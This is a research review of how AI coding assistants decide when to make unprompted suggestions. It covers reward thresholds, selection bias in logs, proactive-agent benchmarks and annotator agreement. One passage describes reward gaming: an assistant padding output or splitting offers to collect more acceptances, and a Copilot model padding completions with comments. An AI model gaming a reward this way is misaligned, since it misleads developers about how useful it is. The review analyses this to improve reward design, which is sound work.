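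Logs leave out much of what determines whether users accept a suggestion. In an earlier study by the same group, 21 programmers reviewed their own sessions and labeled what they had been doing at each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve states. A model predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy without these labels and 83.6% with them. The programmers added the labels afterwards, when they could know whether they had accepted each suggestion, so hindsight may explain some of the gain. Even so, good timing seems to depend heavily on the user's state of mind, which is hard to infer from keystrokes. After a task, the assistant has even less information, because the user may not be typing at all.

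### What acceptance measures

A programmer may ignore a suggestion because it is bad, or because any suggestion would be unwelcome just then. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, De Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) separate these two reasons and note that they often overlap. To address this, they count every time a programmer pressed a key to request a suggestion as a moment when help was wanted, even if the programmer then rejected the result, reasoning that a bad answer doesn't make the request a mistake. They count automatic suggestions as wanted only if the programmer accepted them.

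The idea applies quite directly to finished tasks. If a user reads that the test passes and then types "now add one for the empty list", they would probably have welcomed an offer to write another test. Such requests are one of the few signs that the assistant missed a need. However, they cover only help that the user thought to ask for, and an unprompted message is most valuable when the user wouldn't have thought of it.

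Whether users accept a suggestion also depends on its length. Mozannar and colleagues suspected that a reward model trained on acceptances would favour fragments, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole of it. They tested this on 164 Python problems with known correct solutions. For each problem, they cut the solution off after each token (a word or piece of a word) and had an acceptance model pick the best of these openings. Every opening was part of a correct solution, so the ideal choice was the complete solution. When the model was given the problem's description and at least one line of the solution, its choice ended within the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems, and was a single token for at least 40.

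The experiment is limited because the acceptance model was trained only on Copilot's own suggestions, which may have been short to begin with, and used a compressed representation of the text that may have its own biases. The model also showed no preference for short openings when it was given only the description and no code. But GitHub met a similar problem in its product. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company built the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An early attempt to train with a broader reward led the model to pad its completions with comments instead.

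An assistant that has just repaired a test could exploit an acceptance reward in the same way by asking "Shall I run the tests once more?", which is easy to agree to but worth little. A proposal to restructure the fragile code that caused the failure may be worth far more, even if most users decline it. An assistant could also split one useful offer into five small ones and be rewarded for five acceptances.

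One remedy is to make the reward grow with the size of what the user accepts. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, studied suggestions for ordinary typing. Their reward counts the letters saved, minus a cost α for reading each suggested letter and a fixed cost β for looking at the suggestion at all. For a suggestion of L letters the expected reward is L × (p − α) − β, which is positive when

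p > α + β/L

Longer suggestions therefore need a lower chance of acceptance. With α at 0.08 and β at 0.12, close to the values the researchers used, a two-letter suggestion needs a 14% chance and a twelve-letter one needs 9%. For offers after a task, size would have to mean something like the amount of work saved, which is much harder to count than letters.

### Giving silence a reward of zero

Early Copilot used a separate filter to decide when to request suggestions. In *copilot internals* (2022), Parth Thakkar reverse-engineered Copilot's code and found that the filter was a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language, the last character before the cursor and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot didn't request a suggestion if the model's score was below 15%. The filter did not apply when a user opened the panel of suggestions.

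Cursor, which makes a competing code editor, built the decision into the completion model itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), describe a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

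A model that maximises this reward suggests something when p is above 25% and otherwise stays silent. More generally, with a reward of a for acceptance and −b for rejection, the threshold is

p > b / (a + b)

This is the same threshold as Horvitz's, except that it applies to the probability that the user accepts the suggestion rather than the probability that the user wants help. It depends only on the ratio between the reward for an acceptance and the penalty for a rejection, so rewards of 3 and −1 would also give 25%. If the penalty is as large as the reward, the threshold is 50%, and if it is a ninth as large, the threshold is 10%. If Copilot's score was meant as a probability of acceptance, its 15% threshold implies a reward nearly six times the penalty.

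Comparisons between messages leave a constant in the reward undetermined, and setting the reward for silence to 0 fixes it. The model can learn p from users' behaviour, but the developers set the threshold by choosing a and b, which determine how many rejected suggestions one accepted suggestion is worth. Jackson and colleagues present the three numbers as a simplified illustration. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to suggest further edits elsewhere in the code.

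Cursor trains the model with policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model behaves somewhat randomly so that it tries different actions. The calculation for each update is valid only for suggestions that the current version of the model made, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users and see how they react. In 2025 one such round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which is feasible because the model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor has since trained its coding agent on user responses too.

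The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted 28% more of those it made, relative to the old rate. Multiplying the two changes gives 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions barely moved. Users got about as much help as before with a good deal less clutter. GitHub has published similar figures for three releases of Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code:

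| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot next edit, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The last column assumes that the acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept, and that the tools had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions. Only the April release clearly gave users more code they wanted, but ranking the releases by the rise in acceptance rate alone would put it last.

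De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, measured this trade-off in a live experiment at JetBrains, another maker of code editors. Filters for three programming languages raised the share of shown suggestions that users accepted by 33–48%. The share of all code that came from completions fell by 10–14% in all three languages, but none of these falls was statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group.

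Some reported gains are too large for filtering alone to explain. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter that used only signs of behaviour, such as typing speed and pauses, to predict whether a developer would accept a suggestion. After the filter was introduced, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, and the tool made 35% fewer requests. Even a perfect filter, which blocked only suggestions that developers would have rejected, would have raised the rate to just 28.3%, because the same 18.4 acceptances would be spread over 65 suggestions instead of 100. Something else must have contributed to the rest of the rise. The researchers compared the periods before and after the change, with nine active developers, so a change in the developers' work or in their habits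 with the tool could easily account for it.

A single threshold also can't suit everyone. GitHub reports that some developers found its suggestions too eager while others wanted more of them. Windsurf, which makes another code editor, found that its customers disagreed about which version of its model was better, and added a setting for how assertive the suggestions should be. Such a setting lets each user choose the ratio of b to a in the reward. A coding assistant could offer the same setting for messages after a task, and each user's choice would be a useful label.

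### Moments when the tool showed nothing

All these systems learn from suggestions that an earlier system chose to show. JetBrains researchers have to switch off the existing filters before collecting training data for new ones, because otherwise the old filters would determine which suggestions get a label. Switching them off noticeably annoys users, so the team has much less data for the model that filters finished suggestions.

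The resulting error is called selection bias. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 opportunities to offer something after a task. The user is idle in 500 of them and busy in the other 500. The assistant makes an offer at 90% of the idle moments and 10% of the busy ones. Users accept 40% of offers when idle and 5% when busy.

| | Moments | Offers made | Offers accepted | Accepted if the assistant always offered |
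|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 500 | 450 | 180 | 200 |
| Busy | 500 | 50 | 2.5 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 182.5 | 225 |

In the logs, users accepted 182.5 out of 500 offers, or 36.5%. If the assistant made an offer every time, they would accept 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5%. Cursor's simplified reward has a threshold of 25%, so offering every time looks worthwhile at the logged rate but isn't at the true one. A developer who relied on the logged rate would expect a total reward of 1,000 × (0.365 − 0.25) = 115 from 1,000 offers, but would get 1,000 × (0.225 − 0.25) = −25.

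Inverse-propensity weighting corrects the estimate. The propensity is the probability that the assistant would make an offer in a given situation, here 0.9 or 0.1. Each offer in the logs counts as 1 divided by its propensity, so that it also represents the similar moments when the assistant stayed silent:

estimated acceptance = (1/N) × sum over offers made of (accepted / propensity)

where N is the number of moments and "accepted" is 1 or 0. The 180 acceptances at idle moments count as 180/0.9 = 200, the 2.5 at busy moments count as 2.5/0.1 = 25, and the total of 225 out of 1,000 gives the correct 22.5%. The logs don't even have to list the silent moments, provided the assistant recorded its propensity with each offer. The 450 idle offers stand for 450/0.9 = 500 moments and the 50 busy ones for 50/0.1 = 500, which recovers N as well.

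If the logs show whether the user was idle or busy, a developer can also estimate the acceptance rate for each group separately, which gives 40% for idle users and 5% for busy ones without any weighting. These estimates lead to a better rule, which is to offer only at idle moments. That earns 500 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 75, compared with 0 for never offering. Weighting matters more when the reward model is too simple to capture every difference that influenced the assistant's choices, or when developers want to estimate how a new policy would perform before they release it.

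Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Each acceptance at a busy moment counts ten times, so the estimated total is 220 if users accept two of those 50 offers and 230 if they accept three. For busy moments alone, an acceptance rate of 5% estimated from 50 offers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Weighting also fails if the assistant acted on information that developers didn't record. If it made most of its busy-moment offers to users who had just asked for more help, the 5% would be too high for everyone else, and weights based only on whether users were busy wouldn't correct that.

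If the assistant never makes an offer at busy moments, weighting can't help. The propensity at those moments is zero and there are no acceptances to divide by it, so the formula returns the 200 idle acceptances out of 1,000, or 20%. The result would be the same whether busy users would have accepted every offer or none. The true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, and no amount of extra log data from the same assistant would narrow that range.

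The only way to fix this is for the assistant to intervene sometimes when its current rule favours silence. If it made an offer at a random 5% of the 500 busy moments, that would be 25 offers, of which users would reject about 24. Under the simplified Cursor reward, this would reduce the total reward by about 5 points. Cursor's method includes some of this randomness but can lose it. Once the model's probability of making a suggestion in a given situation gets close to zero, it gets hardly any new data that could show it was wrong. An assistant with a fixed rule against messages after six in the evening would never learn which evening messages people want.

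Records of finished work leave out even more. GitHub first trained its next edit model on pull requests, which are sets of completed changes that programmers submit for review. The pull requests contained almost no examples where the right action was to leave the code alone, and they didn't preserve the order in which programmers had made the edits. The model was worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub then recorded volunteers as they edited code, and later added more examples with no edit so that the model would suggest edits less often.

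Even when users have seen a message, it can be unclear what their lack of reaction means. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train reward models on clicks, copies and skips. They note that this data contains no definite negatives, and that some responses are more likely than others to draw any feedback. Their method therefore estimates which of four hidden groups each example belongs to, instead of treating every missing click as a rejection. The weights in the example above correct for how likely the assistant is to speak, but not for how likely the user is to react.

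### From the cursor to the finished task

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) examines interventions closer to the end of a task. In this five-day field study, an assistant intervened 229 times. Developers engaged with 52% of the 155 interventions that came when they committed their changes (saved a completed piece of work to the project's history), compared with 31% of those that came just after they had declined an edit by the AI. Engagement at commits stayed steady over the five days. One participant explained that developers at that point are "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code".

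The gap fits the idea that people are more open to an interruption between pieces of work, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because someone who has just turned down an edit has already signalled that they don't want this kind of help. Engaging with an offer is also weaker evidence than accepting it. Whether 31% is good enough depends on how much harm the other 69% do. With a threshold of 25%, both kinds of intervention pass. If a needless message does as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold is 50% and only the interventions at commits pass.

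A message that pulls someone back to a finished task probably disrupts them much more than grey text does. Chitnis and colleagues found that looking at a suggestion delayed nine people typing on a keyboard by about 10 milliseconds when it matched what they wanted to type and 50 when it didn't. Developers therefore can't reuse a threshold of 15% or 25% from code completion, but they can reuse the formula with their own estimates of a and b.

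Waiting also matters more after a task. Chitnis and colleagues included it as an explicit action and worked out when it is better than suggesting. Suppose someone has typed "pla" and is equally likely to want "planted" or "plastic". Let the penalty for reading be 0.4 per suggested letter, and ignore the fixed penalty. A correct suggestion now saves four letters and is worth 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, while a wrong one loses 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. The average is 0.4, which is above zero, so a simple threshold rule would show a suggestion. But once the next letter reveals the word, a suggestion is certain to be worth 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. Guessing now and correcting a wrong guess after the next letter is worth only (2.4 + 0.2)/2 = 1.3 on average, so the tool should wait.

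In simulations with an idealised typist, the researchers found no evidence that learning when to wait made typing faster than using a fixed threshold. Reading a suggestion takes so little effort that holding it back gains almost nothing, and the system gets another chance at the next keystroke. After a task, an unwanted message is more disruptive, and an assistant can learn much more by waiting a few hours than by waiting for one more letter. An assistant trained with the reward for silence fixed at 0, and without accounting for later chances to send a message, would therefore send too many messages too early.

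Many useful messages after a task contain nothing to accept. If the assistant writes that a colleague's change has broken the test, the user may read the warning, fix the code by hand and never reply. Cursor's reward would give that message −0.25, the same score as an interruption the user resented.

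## Asking people whether the assistant should have spoken at all

Developers can get a label for that warning by asking someone whether the assistant should have sent it. They can also ask whether the assistant should have sent something on an evening when it sent nothing. A log of acceptances contains no label for such an evening. Nearly all the evidence on these questions again comes from moments when people were in the middle of an activity.

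### A label for "no help needed"

In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) built ProactiveBench, a dataset that much of the later work starts from. Their software recorded what people typed, clicked and opened while coding, writing or going about daily life, and a language model turned the records into short descriptions of events. For each event, nine language models proposed a task the user might want done. When a user merely opened Google's homepage, for example, one model offered to go through their search history and recommend searches.

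The researchers kept the five proposals that were closest to each other in meaning. Three annotators then marked each one "accept", "reject" or "reject all", and the majority decided. "Reject all" meant that nothing in the events suggested a task the user might want to hand over.

This third answer, "reject all", lets annotators label silence as the right choice. Suppose they see five offers made after the failing test was fixed. If they reject each offer separately, the user may still have wanted something that none of the models thought of. Keeping only similar proposals makes this more likely, because it discards the unusual ideas. Choosing "reject all" means that any offer would have been wrong and the assistant should have stayed silent.

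Lu and colleagues turn these labels into a reward:

R = 1 if the agent makes an offer and the user accepts it, or if it stays silent and the user needs no help; otherwise R = 0

The agent's choice depends on how much better an offer scores than silence in the same situation:

| Situation | Reward for the offer | Reward for silence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help needed, offer acceptable | 1 | 0 | +1 |
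| Help needed, offer unacceptable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No help needed | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Let n be the probability that the user needs help, and q the probability that a user who needs help accepts this particular offer. Speaking is better when nq > 1 − n, or

n > 1 / (1 + q)

An offer that everyone in need would accept is worth making when n is above 50%. If only half of them would accept it, n has to be above 67%. Cursor's simplified reward gives silence 0 whether or not the user needed help, whereas this one penalises a missed need as heavily as a false alarm. Its weak point is the middle row, where a useless offer to someone who needs help scores the same as silence, although the user still has to read it.

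### Judges that approve of everything

The annotators produced 1,760 labelled entries. Lu and colleagues used 1,640 to fine-tune LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, as a reward model, and kept 120 for testing. The reward model takes as input the events and the agent's offer, or a note that there was none, and outputs a short explanation followed by "accepted" or "rejected". It is a classifier, so it doesn't produce a graded score as a Bradley–Terry model does.

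On the test entries it reached an F1 score of 91.8%. F1 combines precision, here the share of the model's acceptances that annotators agreed with, and recall, the share of the annotators' acceptances that the model found. The published percentages imply 30 test entries for each of four outcomes. This is how often each judge agreed with the annotators:

| Judge | Missed need | Right silence | Accepted offer | False alarm |
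|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17 | 17 | 26 | 10 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 10 | 25 | 30 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, untrained | 24 | 9 | 29 | 4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained | 24 | 26 | 30 | 30 |

GPT-4o approved 119 of the 120 decisions, whether the agent had spoken or not. Its F1 was 67.0%, barely above the 66.7% that a judge would get by approving everything. It would be useless as a reward, because speaking and staying silent would earn the same score. These models date from 2024 and newer ones judge better, but the table is a good reason to check each outcome separately.

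All ten of the trained reward model's errors concern silence. It approved six silences where the user needed help and rejected four where the user didn't. It judged all 30 false alarms correctly, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%.

### Agents that hardly ever stay silent

Lu and colleagues also trained agents to make the offers, and these did much worse. On 233 events from real users, their best agent, based on Qwen2-7B, missed no needs (100% recall), but the reward model rejected about half of its proposals (49.8% precision). The false alarm rate of 50.2% is the share of proposals that were rejected, including bad proposals to people who did need help. The agent's accuracy was 50.7%, which implies that it stayed silent at only about 2% of events.

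The researchers used the reward model to grade the agents, not to train them, so it didn't cause the pestering. They fine-tuned the agents to imitate 6,790 synthetic examples, in which language models had invented the users' activities. Fine-tuning raised the Qwen agent's precision from 44.0% to 49.8%, so its proposals became somewhat better, but imitating these examples didn't teach restraint. The experiment doesn't show what reinforcement learning on the reward would have done.

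In a second experiment, the researchers showed models the reward model's verdict on a draft proposal and let them revise it. GPT-4o mini's precision rose from 35% to 64%, while its recall fell from 100% to 55%. GPT-4o gained less precision (48% to 55%) and lost about as much recall, so its F1 fell from 65% to 56%. Models tended to go silent once they received feedback. The same reward model gave the feedback and graded the results, which probably inflated the gains, but even so the models missed many more needs after feedback.

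Training can improve both sides at once. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PASK*, used transcripts of real conversations and had the people they came from, or others who knew the field, correct the list of moments when help was needed. Help was needed at 41.9% of the 3,936 turns in their test set. They report accuracy separately for turns with and without a need, then average the two, so an agent that always speaks can score at most 50%:

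| Model | Correct when help was needed | Correct when it wasn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.9% | 93.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 71.2% | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.3% | 78.3% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, before training | 28.8% | 88.9% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, after training | 83.1% | 85.2% | 84.2% |

Training used about 100,000 synthetic examples, followed by reinforcement learning on 2,000 real sessions. The reward included a check on whether the model intervened at an appropriate time and another language model's rating of whether the intervention was necessary. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages, so the synthetic examples may account for most of the improvement.

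Xie and colleagues also found that some models get chattier in long conversations. When there was no need to speak, Gemini 3 Flash correctly stayed silent 96% of the time in the first four turns, but only 73% of the time in turns 57 to 60. Tasks often finish at the end of a long session, so developers should collect labels there too.

When an assistant can choose to stay silent, reinforcement learning can fail to correct its mistakes about when to speak. *CoPlay* (2026), which trains a companion for video games, uses a method that samples several responses to the same situation and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every sample is silent when the companion should have spoken, they all get the same low score, so none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the mistake. *CoPlay* therefore adds a fixed penalty in such cases. An agent that almost always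 speaks has the opposite problem, because the group contains no silent sample that could score higher.

More recent models are better at holding back. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses by ten models to simulated everyday events. When a model did nothing, they accepted the response if restraint was right and otherwise marked it "Inaction". Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30% of its responses, and annotators accepted about three quarters of those. They accepted 72.9% of its responses overall, the highest rate of any model. Qwen3.8-27B did nothing in only 0.4% of cases, so it made no "Inaction" errors, but annotators accepted just 55% of its responses. Across all ten models, speaking too early or doing too much still accounted for 61.2% of the 3,575 rejected responses.

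### Needing help and accepting it

Users sometimes accept offers they don't need, such as an offer to run the tests again. They may also turn down an offer to rewrite a neighbouring file even if they badly need to know that a colleague has broken the test.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, therefore have an agent estimate two probabilities: p_need, that the user needs help, and p_accept, that the user would accept the offer if the agent made it. If a false alarm costs C_FA and a missed need costs C_FN, the expected costs are

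speaking: (1 − p_accept) × C_FA

silence: p_accept × p_need × C_FN

Speaking is at least as good when

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm and 3 for a missed need. The threshold is then 27% if p_need is 0.9 and 77% if p_need is 0.1, so an offer with a 60% chance of acceptance is worth making only in the first case. When the need is certain, the formula reduces to a fixed threshold like the one code completion uses, here 25%.

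The derivation assigns no penalty to an offer that the user accepts without needing it, although the paper's evaluation counts such offers as false alarms. If these offers had the same penalty of 1 as other false alarms, and need and acceptance were independent, the agent should speak only when p_need × p_accept is at least 0.25. When p_need is 0.1, the product can't exceed 0.1, so the agent should never speak. An appendix also gives a different version of the threshold for the code behind one summary measure. This version rises with p_need instead of falling, from 0.23 when p_need is 0.1 to 0.73 when it is 0.9. If the main experiments used this version, they didn't test the rule derived above.

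Fu and colleagues use a majority vote of three language models, rather than a trained reward model, to decide whether the user needed help and would have accepted the offer. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1, also produced the examples that their agent, PRISM, learned to imitate. On ProactiveBench's test events, PRISM reached an F1 of 86.6%, and 22.9% of its proposals were false alarms. The paper compares this with an F1 of 66.5% and a false alarm rate of 50.2% for Lu and colleagues' agent, but those two numbers match the ones in Lu and colleagues' own paper, which used a different judge. PRISM's base model already had a false alarm rate of only 26.7% before training, so much of the apparent progress comes from a newer model, a different judge or both.

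Seven volunteers labelled 229 events as a check. The three-model vote agreed with the volunteers' majority on 89.1% of them. Measured against the volunteers' labels, PRISM had an F1 of 84.9% and a false alarm rate of 25.9%, compared with 82.1% and 29.7% for DeepSeek-R1.

These scores look like progress in restraint. Converting the percentages back into numbers of events gives a different picture:

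| Agent and judge | Offers accepted | Offers rejected | Right silences | Missed needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, judged by models | 157 | 60 | 13 | 3 |
| PRISM, judged by models | 178 | 53 | 0 | 2 |
| PRISM, judged by volunteers | 168 | 59 | 1 | 1 |

PRISM's agent spoke at all but two events. It outperformed its teacher by making better offers, but it stayed silent far less often. F1 doesn't show this difference because it doesn't count correct silences. The way the training examples were chosen may partly explain why the agent was so rarely silent. A formula ranked the teacher's examples, giving 1 point for an accepted offer and subtracting points for inaccurate probabilities. If silence earns no point for acceptance, a correct silence scores at most 0, and the 1,800 top-ranked examples would mostly be accepted offers.

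In one ablation using the model before training, a fixed threshold of 0.5 beat a threshold that varied with p_need, with an F1 of 80.7% against 70.3%. Fu and colleagues blame poor calibration, meaning that when the model put the chance of need at 70%, the true frequency could be quite different. After training, the average gap between predicted and true need was still 21.5 percentage points, and a further correction reduced it to 12.2. The test set probably matters too, because speaking was right at about three quarters of the events, so F1 favours any rule that speaks often. The fixed threshold had a recall of 92%, against 72% for the varying one. In ordinary use, where needs are likely to be rarer, the ranking could change.

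The distinction between need and acceptance still seems worth keeping. Asking annotators about both takes little more work than asking about one, and it would reveal when an assistant makes suggestions that people accept but don't need. But if the best agent on a benchmark is almost never silent, that benchmark can't show whether the distinction improves decisions about when to stay silent.

### Whose judgement to use

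Lu and colleagues' annotators agreed on about 92% of the test entries. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) reports much less agreement. Its three annotators used the same rubric to review 56 actions that an autonomous agent took in the middle of its work, and marked where someone should have intervened. They marked 8, 6 and 15 actions, and no action was marked by all three.

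The two annotators who agreed best gave the same answer for 48 of the 56 actions, or 86%, mostly because both left most actions unmarked. Two people marking 8 and 6 actions at random would agree on 78%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.35 for this pair, 0.09 for the second pair and −0.18 for the third. ProactiveBench's 92% agreement can't be explained this way, because its test set is evenly balanced. Its annotators also had an easier job, since judging an offer on the screen takes less imagination than working out where the assistant should have made one.

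Written rules might help. In *ProACT* (2026), which studies group conversations, reviewers chose silence when nothing had gone wrong, the problem was minor or already solved, there was too little evidence, or speaking would interfere with someone already dealing with it. Developers would benefit from recording which reason applied, because the assistant should wait and look again if there was too little evidence, but drop the subject if the problem was already solved.

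Rules can make annotators agree with each other without making them right about the user. The obvious person to ask about a finished task is whoever requested it. Xie and colleagues came closest to this by using the people behind the transcripts.

It also matters whether silence is among the choices. In *ProactBench* (2026, unrelated to ProactiveBench), people compared ordinary replies with replies that also addressed something the user hadn't asked about. They preferred the second kind in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. The paper suggests generating many such pairs and labelling the more proactive reply as the better one. About one label in five would be wrong if the new pairs resembled the tested ones, and no pair would teach a model when to hold back. According to the paper, the goal is to learn when initiative is welcome, and this requires preferences from real sessions.

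### Simulated users as annotators

Real preferences are expensive to collect, so some researchers have language models play the users. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* took 1,000 fictional adults from a collection based on US census statistics and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. The assistant proposed something at every moment when it might step in. The model playing the persona labelled each proposal as appropriate or not, explained why, and wrote a preferred response. This produced about 100,000 training examples, including judgements that the assistant should have kept quiet.

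Five people checked 600 of the examples. Across 1,000 ratings, they marked the example usable 67.4% of the time, borderline 24.9% and unusable 7.7%. They judged whether a preference was plausible for the person described, which is a much weaker test than whether a real person with that background would hold it. Variety got the lowest score, 3.2 out of 5. This fits the study's finding that going from 100 personas to 1,000 did not improve timing further, perhaps because the extra personas mostly repeated existing preferences.

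The study's timing score is the share of moments at which the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's preference. Choosing at random would score 0.5. The same assistant scored 0.875 when GPT-4.1 simulated the users, as in the training data, but 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama-3.1-70B. It had apparently learned when users simulated by GPT-4.1 prefer to be interrupted, and those preferences differ when other models simulate the users.

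The three simulators also rate the quality of interactions differently. Llama rated the assistant's messages highest for overall quality, at 0.946 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though it disagreed most with the assistant's timing. Claude rated them 0.619.

The researchers also tested their assistant with 34 real people. Each saw ten short illustrated scenes with two responses, one from the personalised assistant and one from an ordinary one, and answered the question "Which assistant response feels more appropriate for this situation?" They chose the personalised response 62% of the time. In a second part, participants rated single messages on five criteria, including whether the assistant had interacted at an appropriate time. In neither part did anyone judge a moment when the assistant had said nothing. The results therefore give some support for the content and manner of the messages, but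 none for the simulated judgements about silence. The paper says simulation is no substitute for evaluation with real users.

Simulated users can still help developers try out a question before they pay people to answer it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) lets its simulated user accept a proposal, reject it or gather more information first. With Claude as the assistant, the simulated user accepted 72.1% of proposals straight away and rejected 7.8%, which leaves about a fifth without an immediate answer. A yes-or-no question would have hidden these cases. The paper treats frequent information-gathering as a sign that the assistant spoke too early, but a careful person might also check before accepting a well-timed offer.

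Some of the 34 participants in the persona study raised the same issue unprompted. When explaining their choices, they said a suggestion had come "too early" or "too late", although they didn't object to its content. A label that records only whether the assistant should have spoken would count those suggestions as unwanted.

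## Asking people when a message should have come

To find out whether a suggestion was bad or only badly timed, researchers can keep its wording fixed and ask people where in the conversation it belonged. Wang and colleagues did this in the group chat study mentioned earlier, which produced the PITCH benchmark. People judged messages from conversations they had taken part in, so they knew what they had wanted at the time. The judgements all concern the middle of a conversation, not the time after a task is finished.

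The study had four phases. Groups of two to four people first chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes, either discussing a research question or planning something such as a trip. They then reread the transcript and wrote factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, such as how long the train from Boston to New York takes. Next, each person independently judged where each message belonged. Finally, they saw one another's answers and could change their own.

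For each message, participants marked an ideal turn, after which the message should appear, and an acceptable window, from when the message becomes relevant to the last point where it is still useful. They could instead choose "do not surface" if they didn't want the message at all. In 35 conversations, 89 people produced 384 messages and 1,091 judgements.

The researchers also had a language model remove phrases such as "as you mentioned earlier" from the messages, because these phrases would reveal where each message was meant to go. Similar phrases need to be removed from messages sent after a task. For example, "Now that the test passes" fits one moment much better than others, whatever the user thinks about timing.

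### Why a window is a better target than a point

All judges chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of messages, but for 77% of messages at least one turn fell within every judge's acceptable window. The median gap between the earliest and latest ideal turns for a message was two turns, and for one message in ten the gap was 19 turns or more.

Some messages had two good places. A suggestion about snacks fitted when a group first mentioned food, and again when it returned to the subject much later. If one person picks turn 10 and another picks turn 40, the average is turn 25, when the group may be discussing hotels and the suggestion would not fit. Wang and colleagues therefore keep every participant's window and any gaps between the windows.

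Using a single ideal turn also makes reasonable choices look like mistakes. After the discussion, a participant's chosen turn matched another participant's ideal turn 40.6% of the time, but fell inside that participant's window 76.1% of the time. A reward for hitting the exact turn would treat most of these choices as errors, and would penalize a message one turn late as much as one thirty turns late.

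Part of that agreement came from the discussion. Before participants saw each other's answers, the two figures were 31.3% and 67.7%. Some people may have changed their answers because they noticed a better place for the message, and others because they gave way to the group. A user working alone with a coding assistant has no such group, so the first answers are probably the better guide for labels after a task.

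Windows are also easier to hit by luck than ideal turns. A randomly chosen turn matches at least one judge's ideal turn 3.7% of the time and falls inside at least one judge's window 25.5% of the time. Adding judges can only widen the range of turns that count as inside a window. Any score based on windows therefore needs a random baseline for comparison.

### Judging afterwards and deciding live

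Wang and colleagues tested 15 language models in 28 configurations. In one test, a model read the whole conversation and picked the best turn for a message. In another, it saw the conversation one turn at a time and decided at each turn whether to send the message, which it could not take back. A third test also went turn by turn but let the model see five turns ahead. The researchers also recruited people online who hadn't taken part in the conversations and had them make the decisions live, one turn at a time.

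| | Matched someone's ideal turn | Fell inside someone's window |
|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Models, live with five turns of lookahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

Given the whole transcript, the models placed messages about as well as the participants did. When they had to decide live, they sent 46.4% of messages before anyone's window had opened and only 1.0% after every window had closed. The five extra turns helped little, perhaps because the early messages came 15 turns too soon on average.

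Lay people also placed the message early in 39.7% of cases. They matched an ideal turn 4.7 percentage points more often than the models, but that difference could be chance. The paper gives the number of lay placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another, and even 331 is too few to rule chance out. The best model configuration, Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the lay average.

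Models send the message too early partly because of the form of the live task. A message can go out only once, and each turn before the window opens is another chance to send it too soon. Suppose the window opens after 25 turns, and at each of those turns a model has an independent 2.5% chance of wrongly deciding to send. The chance that it sends too early is then 1 − 0.975²⁵, or 47%, even though it has a 97.5% chance of being right at each decision.

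An assistant that watches for a good moment after a task has the same problem. With 90 checks overnight and a 1% error rate per check, it would send a message meant for the morning too early on about 60% of nights. To keep that below 10%, it could make no more than about one error in 850 checks. Accuracy per check is therefore a poor measure of timing, and developers should measure the share of waits that end too early.

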